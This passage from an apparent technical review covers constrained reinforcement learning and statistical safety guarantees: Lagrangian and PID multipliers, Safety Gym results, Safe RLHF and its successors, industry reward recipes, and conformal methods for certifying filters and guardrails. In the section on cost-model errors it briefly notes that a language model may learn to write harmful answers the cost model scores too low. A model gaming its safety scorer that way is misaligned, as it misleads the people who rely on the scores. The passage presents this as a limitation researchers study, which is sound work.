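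new λ = old λ + η × (measured cost − limit), or 0 if this is negative

Spoor and colleagues start the multiplier λ at 1 and set its step size η to 0.035. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the first batch has an average cost of 60. The multiplier rises to 1 + 0.035 × 35 = 2.225. A riskier manoeuvre that adds 3 points of reward and 2 of cost gained a net 1 point under the old multiplier, but now it loses 1.45, so training discourages it.

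If the next two batches have costs of 40 and 20, λ rises to 2.75 and then falls to 2.575. By then the cost is below the limit, but λ is still higher than after the first batch. The policy may therefore become too cautious until λ falls further, after which the cost can rise again. Such oscillations are a known weakness of the method.

The theory of multipliers mostly concerns the end of training. As Spoor and colleagues recount, Borkar proved in 2005 that the multiplier converges to its best value if the policy adapts much faster than the multiplier does. In 2019 Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved that solving the problem with multipliers can, in principle, give the same answer as solving the constrained problem directly. Neither result guarantees that the policies will stay within the limit during training.

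"Constrained Policy Optimization" uses this weakness to argue for CPO, which calculates its multiplier afresh at every update instead of gradually adjusting the old one. In the paper's experiments, the ordinary method's costs jumped when the four-legged robot suddenly learned to run, because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its return. The experiments tried only two step sizes for the multiplier, and the paper reports results for the better one.

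### Safety Gym

Two years later, a larger study reversed this result. *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced OpenAI's Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for testing constrained algorithms. Achiam had led the work on CPO, so he was testing his own algorithm.

Safety Gym has three robots: a car, a four-legged robot called Doggo, and a simple robot that moves on a flat surface. Each robot has to reach a goal, press the correct buttons or push a box, and each task has two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 constrained environments. Dangers include forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving objects, and the layout changes in every episode so that a robot cannot memorise a safe route. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds a cost of 1, and Ray and colleagues allowed an average total cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

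They trained each of five algorithms three times in each environment, for 10 million steps with the simpler robots and 100 million with Doggo. The table gives the results at the end of training relative to ordinary PPO, which ignores costs. "Excess cost" is how far the average cost exceeds the limit.

| Algorithm | Return, all 18 | Excess cost, all 18 | Return, Doggo | Excess cost, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
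| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 98% of the excess cost, while CPO removed only 41%. With Doggo, CPO had a slightly higher excess cost than PPO, even though PPO does not constrain costs. Ray and colleagues concluded that approximation errors prevented CPO from meeting the limit in almost all the environments, and that these environments were probably harder than those in the 2017 paper. OpenAI's announcement described the finding as "overturning a previous result in the field".

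The comparison was not entirely even, because Ray and colleagues left out the network that predicted danger for CPO in the 2017 paper and tuned every algorithm by hand. But the 2017 paper reported that CPO came close to the limit without this network, so its absence is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The Lagrangian methods also lost most of the return, and with Doggo they earned almost none. A robot that has not learned its task can easily stay within a cost limit, just as a Seldonian algorithm can meet any requirement by always returning No Solution Found. The robots were also unsafe while they learned. Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms that learn only from fresh experience must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. That is acceptable in a simulator but not with a machine that could injure someone on its first attempt.

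Critics of constrained reinforcement learning also object that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. Ray and colleagues reply that developers could learn costs from human judgements, as they already do with rewards, and that a rule such as not hitting people should transfer between tasks better than a reward would. The reply is plausible, but Safety Gym cannot test it because its costs are simple and fixed in advance.

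### Achiam's account and the PID method

In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) reports that CPO adapted quickly but failed on harder tasks because of its approximations. Lagrangian methods worked on a wider range of tasks but reacted slowly. Achiam and colleagues then looked for a Lagrangian method that reacted faster, rather than trying to bring CPO's code closer to its theorem.

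They found one in control engineering. A thermostat that responds only to the accumulated error keeps heating after the room is warm enough. The ordinary multiplier has the same fault, since it is essentially a running total of past violations. Engineers commonly use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which also responds to the present error and to how fast the error is changing. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel applied this to the multiplier in 2020:

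λ = K_P × present excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × recent rise in cost

If the result is negative, λ is 0. In the earlier example, the multiplier was 2.225, 2.75 and 2.575 at costs of 60, 40 and 20. Adding a proportional term of 0.035 times the current excess changes these values to 3.45, 3.28 and 2.40. The multiplier starts higher and begins to fall as soon as the cost does. The derivative term raises it when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still within the limit.

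Achiam reports that this small change made training more stable and less sensitive to its settings. The evidence comes from experiments in Safety Gym, and the method has no bound like the one in the CPO paper. The researchers who had proved that bound came to prefer this method because it kept costs closer to the limit.

Safety Gym helps to check whether a learning procedure is well designed, but Achiam writes in the thesis that it is "not useful for evaluating the safety of a system aimed at deployment". He notes that even the best constrained algorithm will not make a chatbot's medical advice reliable unless someone has assembled correct medical data and a way to measure errors. He also criticises AI safety researchers for neglecting the hazard analyses and safety reviews that are routine in nuclear and aerospace engineering.

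OpenAI has since archived the code for Safety Gym and its algorithms, and expects no further updates. Companies often stop maintaining research code once a project ends, so this is weak evidence about the value of the methods. Academic researchers have continued the work with a successor, Safety Gymnasium, and Safe RLHF later applied multipliers to language models.

### How sensitive multipliers are

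Spoor and colleagues tested how much results depend on the multiplier in Safety Gymnasium. They trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight tasks, and compared the best fixed value with the ordinary update and the PID update. They used two cost limits per task and ten runs per setting, for 2,480 runs in total.

No method was consistently best, and changing only the cost limit could change which one did best. Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, the ordinary update kept the average cost within the limit 12 times, while the PID update and the fixed multiplier each did so nine times. On one navigation task with a limit of 10, the PID update ended with an average cost of 27.5. The ordinary update ended at 9.1, but its return was less than a third of the PID update's.

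Spoor and colleagues tried only one configuration of the PID method, with no derivative term and with an integral coefficient 350 times smaller than the step size of the ordinary update. The multiplier may have accumulated violations too slowly to rise far enough. But that would still support their more general point, since a user who has to find the right coefficients by experiment must do much of the tuning that multipliers were supposed to remove.

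The variation between runs matters more to anyone who wants a guarantee. On one task with a cost limit of 25, the PID update had an average cost of 24.85 across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.39. The average meets the limit, but some of the policies almost certainly do not, and a company would deploy only one of them. Spoor and colleagues ask whether users should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. This would help, but the method provides no way to work out how much stricter the limit should be.

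### Attempts to restore a guarantee

Chamon and Ribeiro tried to supply the missing theory in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020). They studied supervised learning from i.i.d. examples, where the learner minimises one average loss while keeping others below set limits. Their definition of success requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model performs almost as well as the best permissible model and exceeds no limit by more than a small tolerance. They proved that if a learner can achieve the ordinary PAC guarantee for a class of models, it can also achieve this guarantee with constraints. They also showed that alternating between training the model and updating the multipliers can come close to the solution.

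Two of the conditions are hard to meet with large networks. For each value of the multipliers, training must find a nearly optimal model, and nobody can normally verify that it has. The proof also relies on uniform convergence, the same requirement that makes classical PAC bounds vacuous for large networks. The theorem explains why multiplier methods are reasonable, but it does not give a company a usable limit on a particular model's violations.

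A company could instead test the finished policy on new episodes, although it can need many of them when costs vary widely. In Safety Gym, an episode's cost can range from 0 to 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that a policy with an average cost of 20 meets a limit of 25, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 60,000 episodes. That is 60 million steps, six times as many as Ray and colleagues used to train the simpler robots. A bound that uses the observed variance would require far fewer episodes if very high costs are rare.

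Such a test cannot protect anyone during training. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) aims to provide that protection, and it counts CPO among the algorithms that ensure safety only once training has converged. Its method learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, samples many plausible versions of that model, and requires the policy to stay within the cost limit in all of them. The paper proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof requires a prior model whose error has a known bound, and at least one policy that is safe under every version of the environment consistent with that model.

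The formula from Vignola and colleagues also requires a very large number of samples, which grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the environment's state. If each quantity adds 1 to the exponent, 95% confidence requires about 66,000 samples for ten quantities and 1.5 billion for twenty. They find that far fewer are enough in practice, and they have used the method on a real robot as well as in simulation. For larger problems, they replace the statistical model in the proof with a group of neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

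## Safety constraints in language-model fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a chatbot wants helpful answers and few harmful ones, and these goals often conflict. In standard RLHF, the people who compare answers must weigh the two goals themselves, because a single reward model learns from their overall preferences. In 2023, researchers at Peking University scored harm separately and set a limit on it, using the Lagrange multipliers of constrained reinforcement learning. In 2025, a group that included Thomas added a Seldonian safety test.

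### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. A safe answer had to pose no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The workers then compared answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can be rated more helpful while a refusal is rated less harmful. Separating the two questions also raised agreement between workers from 62% for a single overall preference to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety.

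The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm comparisons and the safety labels. The labels give the cost model's zero point a meaning, because training pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. The score also implies a probability that an answer is unsafe:

probability of being unsafe = 1 / (1 + e^(−cost))

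A cost of 0 means 50%, and a cost of 5 means 99.3%.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but they considered this too hard to achieve with reinforcement learning. They limited the average cost instead, using the same kind of multiplier as in Safety Gym.

Safe RLHF fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in three rounds. Before the second and third, researchers looked for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the data. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. The new prompts and labels must explain part of this improvement. To isolate the effect of the multiplier, which adjusts the penalty for harmful answers during training, the researchers also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. None balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the multiplier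 did. Like other multiplier methods, however, Safe RLHF has no delta, the user-chosen limit on the probability that training returns an unsafe model.

### When safe answers offset harmful ones

A limit on average cost lets safe answers offset harmful ones, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls "safety compensation". In its example, a model answers two prompts, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful.

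The problem is worse because costs have no lower limit. Reducing an answer's cost from −5 to −10 lowers its estimated probability of being unsafe from 0.7% to 0.005%, which hardly matters, but it lets another answer's cost rise by 5 without raising the average. If the cost were 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, the average would be the share of harmful answers, and an extremely safe answer would count no more than an ordinary safe one.

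Peng and colleagues, two of whom worked at the AI company SenseTime, found this effect in practice. When they trained Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, the average cost was −6.92, well below the limit of zero, but 23% of the answers had a cost above zero.

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts every negative cost as zero. The costs in the example become 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and the penalty continues. On answers within the limit, RePO trains only for helpfulness, and the penalty weight never falls. The researchers prove that the ideal version of this problem is equivalent to requiring every answer to be within the limit. Their code caps the penalty weight, and the trained Llama model still exceeded the limit on 8.5% of answers. That is much lower than 23%, and RePO slightly increased the model's helpfulness score, whereas Safe RLHF reduced it.

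A later method, from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), uses the whole distribution of costs. It sorts the costs of the new model's answers and those of a reference model into two lists, each from lowest to highest. It then compares the lists rank by rank, adds up the improvements and requires the total to reach a set amount. The user can give more weight to the worst answers.

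This constraint ignores the ranks at which the new model is worse, so large improvements among mild answers could still satisfy it while the worst answers became more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of lower risk depends on the new model no longer being worse at any rank, which they say typically happens towards the end of training. In their experiments, the cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers safe, compared with 88–97% for the different versions of the new method. The version that reached 97% won 29% and lost 25% of its comparisons with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

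### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, one of them at Sony AI, had already applied the Seldonian approach to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, keeps the separate reward and cost models of Safe RLHF and adds the Seldonian procedure of splitting the data, using one part to choose a single candidate model and the other to test whether it is safe.

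The test is much easier to run for language models than in medicine or advertising, because the candidate model can answer the held-out prompts itself and nobody has to act on the answers. The method therefore needs no importance weights, which were the main reason earlier guarantees required so much data.

During training, HC-RLHF uses an intentionally pessimistic limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

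K is large when the training batches or the test set are small. For a batch of B prompts and a test set of n prompts, it is:

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

Here t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.3 for a delta of 0.1. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. They added the extra margin because a model trained repeatedly on the same prompts can look safer than it is.

Suppose a training batch has 64 prompts, the test set has 4,000, and costs have a standard deviation of 10. K is then about 0.69, so the training target is an average cost 6.9 below the limit.

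In the safety test, the candidate answers each held-out prompt and the cost model scores the answers. A t-test then gives an upper bound on the expected cost:

average cost + t × standard deviation / √n

The candidate passes if this bound is within the limit. In the example, the test adds 0.2 to the average cost, so the training margin is about 34 times as wide as the margin needed to pass.

The theorem gives the usual Seldonian guarantee for the expected cost. It assumes that the cost estimates are normally distributed, which is rarely exactly true, but the average of several thousand costs will usually be close to normal unless a few extreme values dominate it. The theorem also requires users' prompts to come from the same source as the test prompts, but the researchers acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

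The published algorithm also has a small error. It compares the bound on the raw cost with zero, so its test matches the theorem only when the limit is zero. Subtracting the limit from each score before the test would fix this.

The paper's appendix offers Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, but this requires scores with a known range, which a learned cost model does not naturally produce. Scoring each answer as 0 for safe or 1 for harmful would give the scores a known range. With 4,000 test prompts and a delta of 0.1, Hoeffding's margin would be 1.7 percentage points on the share of harmful answers. Using Hoeffding's inequality with these binary scores would make the guarantee exact. It would also prevent safety compensation, which remains possible in a model that HC-RLHF certifies because the method still limits an average score.

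### Thirty trials and five limits

The researchers tested the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each run used 1,000 training prompts resampled from a larger set, a cost limit of zero and a delta of 0.1. They measured each returned model's average cost on a large separate set of prompts, and none of the 30 exceeded the limit.

If the true failure rate were p, the chance of no failures in 30 independent trials would be (1 − p)^30, which falls to 5% when p is 9.5%. The 30 trials without a failure therefore give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. With 28 trials, the upper limit would have been above 10%. This calculation assumes independent trials, but the resampled training sets came from the same prompts and all the trials depended on learned scores of harm.

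The experiment also provides little evidence about the safety test, because every candidate passed and the researchers would have ended up with the same 30 models without it. The wide training margin may explain this, since a candidate far below the limit is unlikely to fail. A more demanding experiment would use candidates whose average cost is slightly above the limit and count how often the test wrongly accepts them.

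A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B, using 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. The researchers ran each method once at each of five cost limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12.

Single trials cannot establish a failure rate, as the researchers acknowledge. One would also expect this pattern from the two training limits. Safe RLHF trains to the limit itself, so a small error can put the model over it, whereas HC-RLHF trains to a point well below it. Safe RLHF met the limit of −7, and a model that does so also meets limits of −4 and 0. A user who needs an average cost of zero could therefore train with Safe RLHF at a stricter limit and apply the same held-out test to the resulting model. Unlike ordinary multiplier methods, HC-RLHF provides a formula for how much stricter the limit should be, but the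 formula includes the two factors chosen by experiment.

GPT-4o mini also compared answers to 100 new prompts from the two Llama models, one trained with HC-RLHF and the other with Safe RLHF. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the models were equally harmless. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times. This suggests that the pessimistic constraint did not make the model unhelpful, at least for a model of this size.

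### Errors in the cost model

The HC-RLHF certificate applies to the average score from the cost model, so it does not cover that model's mistakes. The final cost model in the Safe RLHF study correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe, and correctly identified the more harmful of two answers 70% of the time. Using more test prompts would make the estimate of the average score more precise but would not correct these errors.

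Training can also make the errors more common. A language model rewarded for low scores from the cost model may learn to write harmful answers that the cost model scores too low. HC-RLHF tests the candidate on new prompts but uses the same cost model as in training, so the test would also score such answers too low.

HC-RLHF's cost model also has an arbitrary zero point. The researchers trained it only on comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues had used, and a comparison depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the training loss unchanged, but a language model with an average cost of −3 would now score 2 and fail a limit of zero that it had passed before. The limit therefore has no fixed relation to what people consider safe unless someone checks the scores against labelled answers.

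*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) compared Safe RLHF's cost model with a new one trained only on safe and unsafe labels. Safe RLHF answered 1,000 prompts. Its cost model rated 94 of the answers safe, while the new model rated 786 safe, and human experts agreed with 714 of those 786 ratings. Safe RLHF's cost model also seemed to react to words such as "dangerous" in harmless answers. In one case, it gave an unsafe score to an answer that advised the user to call a locksmith.

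This evidence comes from the developers of a rival method, and it conflicts with earlier results. Peng and colleagues found that a Safe RLHF cost model rated 91% of a Safe RLHF model's answers safe, compared with 9% in this study. The two studies used different prompts, but the gap is so large that they may also have applied the cost model differently.

Pandit and colleagues argue that comparisons push the scores of safe answers above zero, because the number of comparisons grows much faster than the number of labels. Five answers have five labels but ten possible comparisons. However, the formula that Dai and colleagues published includes both answers' labels in every comparison, so the labels gain weight at the same rate. If the labels were consistent and the cost model could score each answer separately, that formula would not give a safe answer a score above zero. Sensitivity to keywords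 is therefore a more convincing explanation.

For a safety certificate, rating a harmful answer safe is a worse error than rating a safe answer harmful. Safe RLHF's cost model rated 94 answers safe, and experts judged 8 of them unsafe. The rival model rated 786 answers safe, and experts judged 72 of them unsafe, which is also about 9%. A language model could therefore have every answer rated safe and still give harmful answers fairly often.

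The rival method's guarantee has similar limits. It replaces the multiplier with a large fixed penalty on any average cost above the limit. If rewards never exceed 10 and the user will tolerate an excess of 0.1, the theorem requires a penalty weight of at least 100. Pandit and colleagues say that in practice they use a moderate weight and don't use information about the largest reward. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible model, and it covers harm only as measured by the learned cost model.

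A company could instead ask people to label the answers in the final safety test. If a worker labelled 30 answers an hour and earned $9.09 an hour, the highest average wage Dai and colleagues report, labelling 4,000 answers would cost about $1,200. The bound would then apply to human judgements of harm. Those judgements are imperfect too, because the crowdworkers agreed on safety only two thirds of the time. But the language model would not have trained against them directly.

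Some theoretical work removes the learned models from training. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier Safe RLHF methods "have only been validated empirically" and proves that two algorithms approach the best solution using human preferences directly, without fitting a reward model. Such methods can expose people to unsafe answers during training, because they collect feedback by running slightly altered versions of the current policy. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps all these versions within the safety limits.

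### Training recipes at Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI

Companies have also scored safety and helpfulness separately in training, but their published recipes combine the two scores in simpler ways. *Llama 2* (2023), which Meta published shortly before Safe RLHF appeared, describes one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. For each answer, training used the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score.

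Meta's rule resembles a limit on each answer, since helpfulness counts only once the answer passes the safety threshold. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers that fell below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The others could still earn a reward for helpfulness unless Meta had tagged the prompt. No multiplier adjusted the threshold during training, and the rule set no limit on how often the finished model could give unsafe answers.

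*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a different division. DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Each general prompt belonged to either the safety data or the helpfulness data, and only the corresponding model scored the answer. Like Pandit and colleagues, DeepSeek trained its safety model on labels for individual answers rather than comparisons. But the reward doesn't explicitly weight safety against helpfulness, so the balance depends partly on how many prompts of each kind the company includes.

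OpenAI multiplies the two scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which OpenAI used in GPT-5. For safety-related prompts, one model scores how well an answer follows OpenAI's safety policy and another scores its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. The reward is:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and receives no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal can still receive a high reward if it includes an explanation and a useful alternative. Unlike in Safe RLHF, an extremely safe answer to one prompt cannot cancel out many harmful answers to others, because the safety and helpfulness scores are both capped.

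Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but the reward formula allows some trade-offs between helpfulness and safety. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety because it slightly violates the policy. Its reward is 0.6, while a fully compliant overview with a helpfulness score of 0.5 earns 0.5, so training favours the detailed answer. A constraint would rule out that answer if its safety score were below the permitted level.

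None of these three reward designs contains a limit on average harm, a Lagrange multiplier or a statistical pass/fail test. They show that some widely used models were trained with separate safety scores but without the rest of the constrained method. Three recipes from 2023 and 2025 cannot establish what every laboratory does in late 2026, and companies may use unpublished methods.

Complexity is one plausible reason. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and unstable than standard RLHF because it adjusts the language model and the multiplier at the same time. Dai and colleagues' experiments give some reason to accept this complexity, but they compared the multiplier only with fixed weighted sums, not with Meta's threshold or OpenAI's product. OpenAI compared its method with its earlier refusal training, not with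 a constrained method. The published evidence therefore does not settle which approach gives safer models for the same loss of helpfulness.

A shortage of test prompts is a less likely reason. OpenAI evaluated its method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts sampled from ChatGPT use. With that many independent prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.3 percentage points, at 95% confidence, on the share of answers that the automated grader labels unsafe.

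## Certifying a finished model from the outside

Many companies use a model they did not train and cannot retrain. They can still add a rule that decides when to accept, block or cut short the model's output. The rule usually has one threshold, and about a hundred labelled examples can be enough to set it with a statistical guarantee.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers. The user chooses how often the set must contain the correct one, such as 90% of the time. The method needs calibration examples, which have known answers and were not used in training. For each example, a score measures how poorly the correct answer fits the model's prediction. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. For a new input, the method returns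 every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

The proof is short. If the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the correct answer when that score is among the lowest 90, which happens with probability 90%. The proof does not depend on how the model works or how good it is. A poor model produces large, unhelpful sets, but they still contain the correct answer 90% of the time.

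### Choosing a threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea from missed answers to any bounded loss that never rises as the rule becomes stricter. Suppose a filter gives each chatbot answer a harm score from 0 to 1 and blocks answers that reach a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. A company has 99 answers that people labelled harmful, and it wants the filter to miss at most 10% of such answers. With invented numbers, the calibration might look like this:

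| Threshold | Harmful answers missed, of 99 | (Misses + 1) / 100 | Probability of so few misses if the true rate were 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1% | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 7% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 10% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 13 | 14% | 88% |

Conformal risk control picks the loosest threshold at which the third column is within the limit, which is 0.5. It adds the extra 1 to count the next harmful answer as a miss, because that answer's score is still unknown.

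This guarantee limits the miss rate only on average over many possible calibration sets and has no delta, so the threshold from any one set may be too loose. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues allowed a medical imaging model to miss 10% of the pixels showing gut polyps. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit. Some of this variation comes from the finite test sets, but a company that calibrates only once cannot know whether its threshold is too loose.

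*Learn then Test*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) published a year earlier, does use a delta. It accepts a threshold only if the observed number of misses, or fewer, would be unlikely at a true miss rate of 10%. With delta at 0.05, this probability, shown in the last column, must be at most 5%. One version starts at the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure. In the example it accepts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, rejects 0.4 and returns 0.3. The company can then state with 95% confidence that the filter misses at most 10% of harmful answers from this source. This version needs no correction for testing several thresholds, because it can err only if it accepts the first unacceptable threshold it reaches, and the probability of that is at most 5%.

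If no threshold passes, Learn then Test returns nothing, like a Seldonian algorithm that returns No Solution Found. Learn then Test also works for losses that sometimes rise as the rule becomes stricter, for which ordinary conformal risk control can fail badly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the ordinary proof works because a loss that never rises makes the algorithm stable when an example is added, and this stability gives the guarantee. Other stable algorithms can therefore have a guarantee.

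These methods suit large pretrained models because they need only the model's outputs and a labelled sample. Their formulas do not depend on the number of parameters, which makes many training-set bounds useless for large models. The company can also apply every threshold to the same recorded scores, so it needs no importance weights. The choice of inequality still matters with small samples. The last column of the table uses the exact binomial distribution. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin for 99 examples is 12 percentage points, so every threshold would have failed, even the one with no misses.

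### Stopping a language model early

Some of the clearest uses in language models reduce computation. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) presented CALM, a method developed mainly at Google Research. A language model normally passes every token through all its layers. CALM skips the remaining layers once the model's confidence in the next token reaches a threshold. Learn then Test sets this threshold so that the average quality score falls by no more than a chosen amount.

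The researchers tested CALM on a model with eight layers, at 95% confidence. When they allowed a loss of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model used an average of 1.73 layers per token for summarization and ran an estimated 3.5 times as fast. Translation ran 2.7 times as fast and question answering 1.6 times. With an allowed loss of 0.02, summarization and translation ran about twice as fast. The confidence measure behind these results roughly doubled the total arithmetic for summarization, although much of it could run in parallel.

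If no threshold passes the test, CALM uses all the layers and produces the ordinary model's output, so the company loses only the speed-up.

Stopping a reasoning model early offers a similar saving. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) describes a model that wrote 1,060 tokens of reasoning about two people's ages, although it would have given the correct answer after 512. Dong and colleagues used Learn then Test to limit the share of questions that full reasoning answers correctly but early stopping does not. Across 15 combinations of model and task, a learned stopping rule saved 22.7% of the tokens on average. A fixed token limit, certified in the same way, saved 20.5%, so most of the saving did not require a learned rule.

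*Conformal Thinking* (2026) set stopping thresholds for the model Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, using 50 validation examples in each of 40 random splits. The error on new questions stayed below the limit with a finite-sample correction, but without it many individual runs exceeded the limit, even though the average error was acceptable.

It is harder to establish whether companies use these methods in production, because a company could calibrate a threshold this way without publishing the fact. Schuster and colleagues tested CALM on benchmarks. Dong and colleagues also measured response times on a standard serving engine, but not with live customer traffic. The times fell in proportion to the reduction in tokens generated. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote in *Learn then Test* that Facebook had deployed the object detector in one of their experiments "without any rigorous notion of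 uncertainty".

### Certificates for guardrails

A guardrail is a filter that blocks dangerous inputs or outputs. Some companies use a general-purpose language model as the filter, with a system prompt that tells it what to block. The model often replies only "block" or "allow", so there is no score to set a threshold on. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (2026), by Jawad, Landeau and colleagues at the consultancy Capgemini, therefore certifies the system prompt. Unlike PAC-Bayes certificates for judges, this certificate doesn't require access to the model's weights.

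Their simpler method generates 20 candidate prompts and tests them on held-out attacks, with a statistical correction for testing 20 prompts. It then picks the passing prompt that blocks the fewest harmless messages. The researchers tried limits of 10%, 20% and 30% on missed attacks, with 90% confidence, for two models and two sets of attacks. No prompt passed in four of the 12 combinations.

Prompts seem to fail certification for two reasons. The first is that a small data set leaves little room for error. The smaller set has only 149 attacks for certification, so a prompt can miss at most five of them, or 3.4%, to pass a limit of 10%. The second is that the search did not find a good enough prompt. The larger set has 903 attacks, and a prompt can miss about 16.5% of them and still pass a limit of 20%, yet none of the 20 prompts for one of the models passed.

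A second method rewrites prompts in response to the test results. It has only restricted access to those results, because unrestricted access would invalidate the test. It returned a prompt in all 12 settings, but sometimes the resulting guardrail blocked many harmless messages from ordinary users. With a 10% limit on the larger set, one model's guardrail allowed only 58% of harmless messages, compared with 86% at a limit of 20%.

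The guarantee held up well when the researchers repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of the larger set with a limit of 20%. One run returned nothing, and the other 49 stayed within the limit, with an average miss rate of 9%. A limit of 10% to 30% is still far too loose for a guardrail that has to stop a serious attack alone, and Jawad and colleagues recommend certified prompts as one of several layers of defence.

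In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) instead looked inside guardrail classifiers, which are models trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They trained three classifiers on toxic language and recorded how each one represented 10,000 known harmful prompts just before its final calculation. They drew boxes around these representations and checked whether the classifier would flag every point inside. Every configuration failed this check, which is unsurprising because some of the prompts used to draw the boxes already scored far below the classifiers' thresholds for flagging a prompt.

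They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the representations and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier would flag:

| Classifier | Harmful test prompts flagged | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% |

Certified coverage was lower than the test score for two of the classifiers but slightly higher for GPT-2. The gap for Llama may be due more to the fitted distribution than to the classifier. The Llama classifier's threshold equals the lowest score among 100 harmful test prompts, so it necessarily classifies all of those prompts correctly. By the reasoning behind conformal prediction, another harmful prompt from the same source has only about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring lower, which is hard to reconcile with a certified miss rate of 20%. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution they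 used for Llama ignores correlations between features.

### Bounds on one prompt's responses

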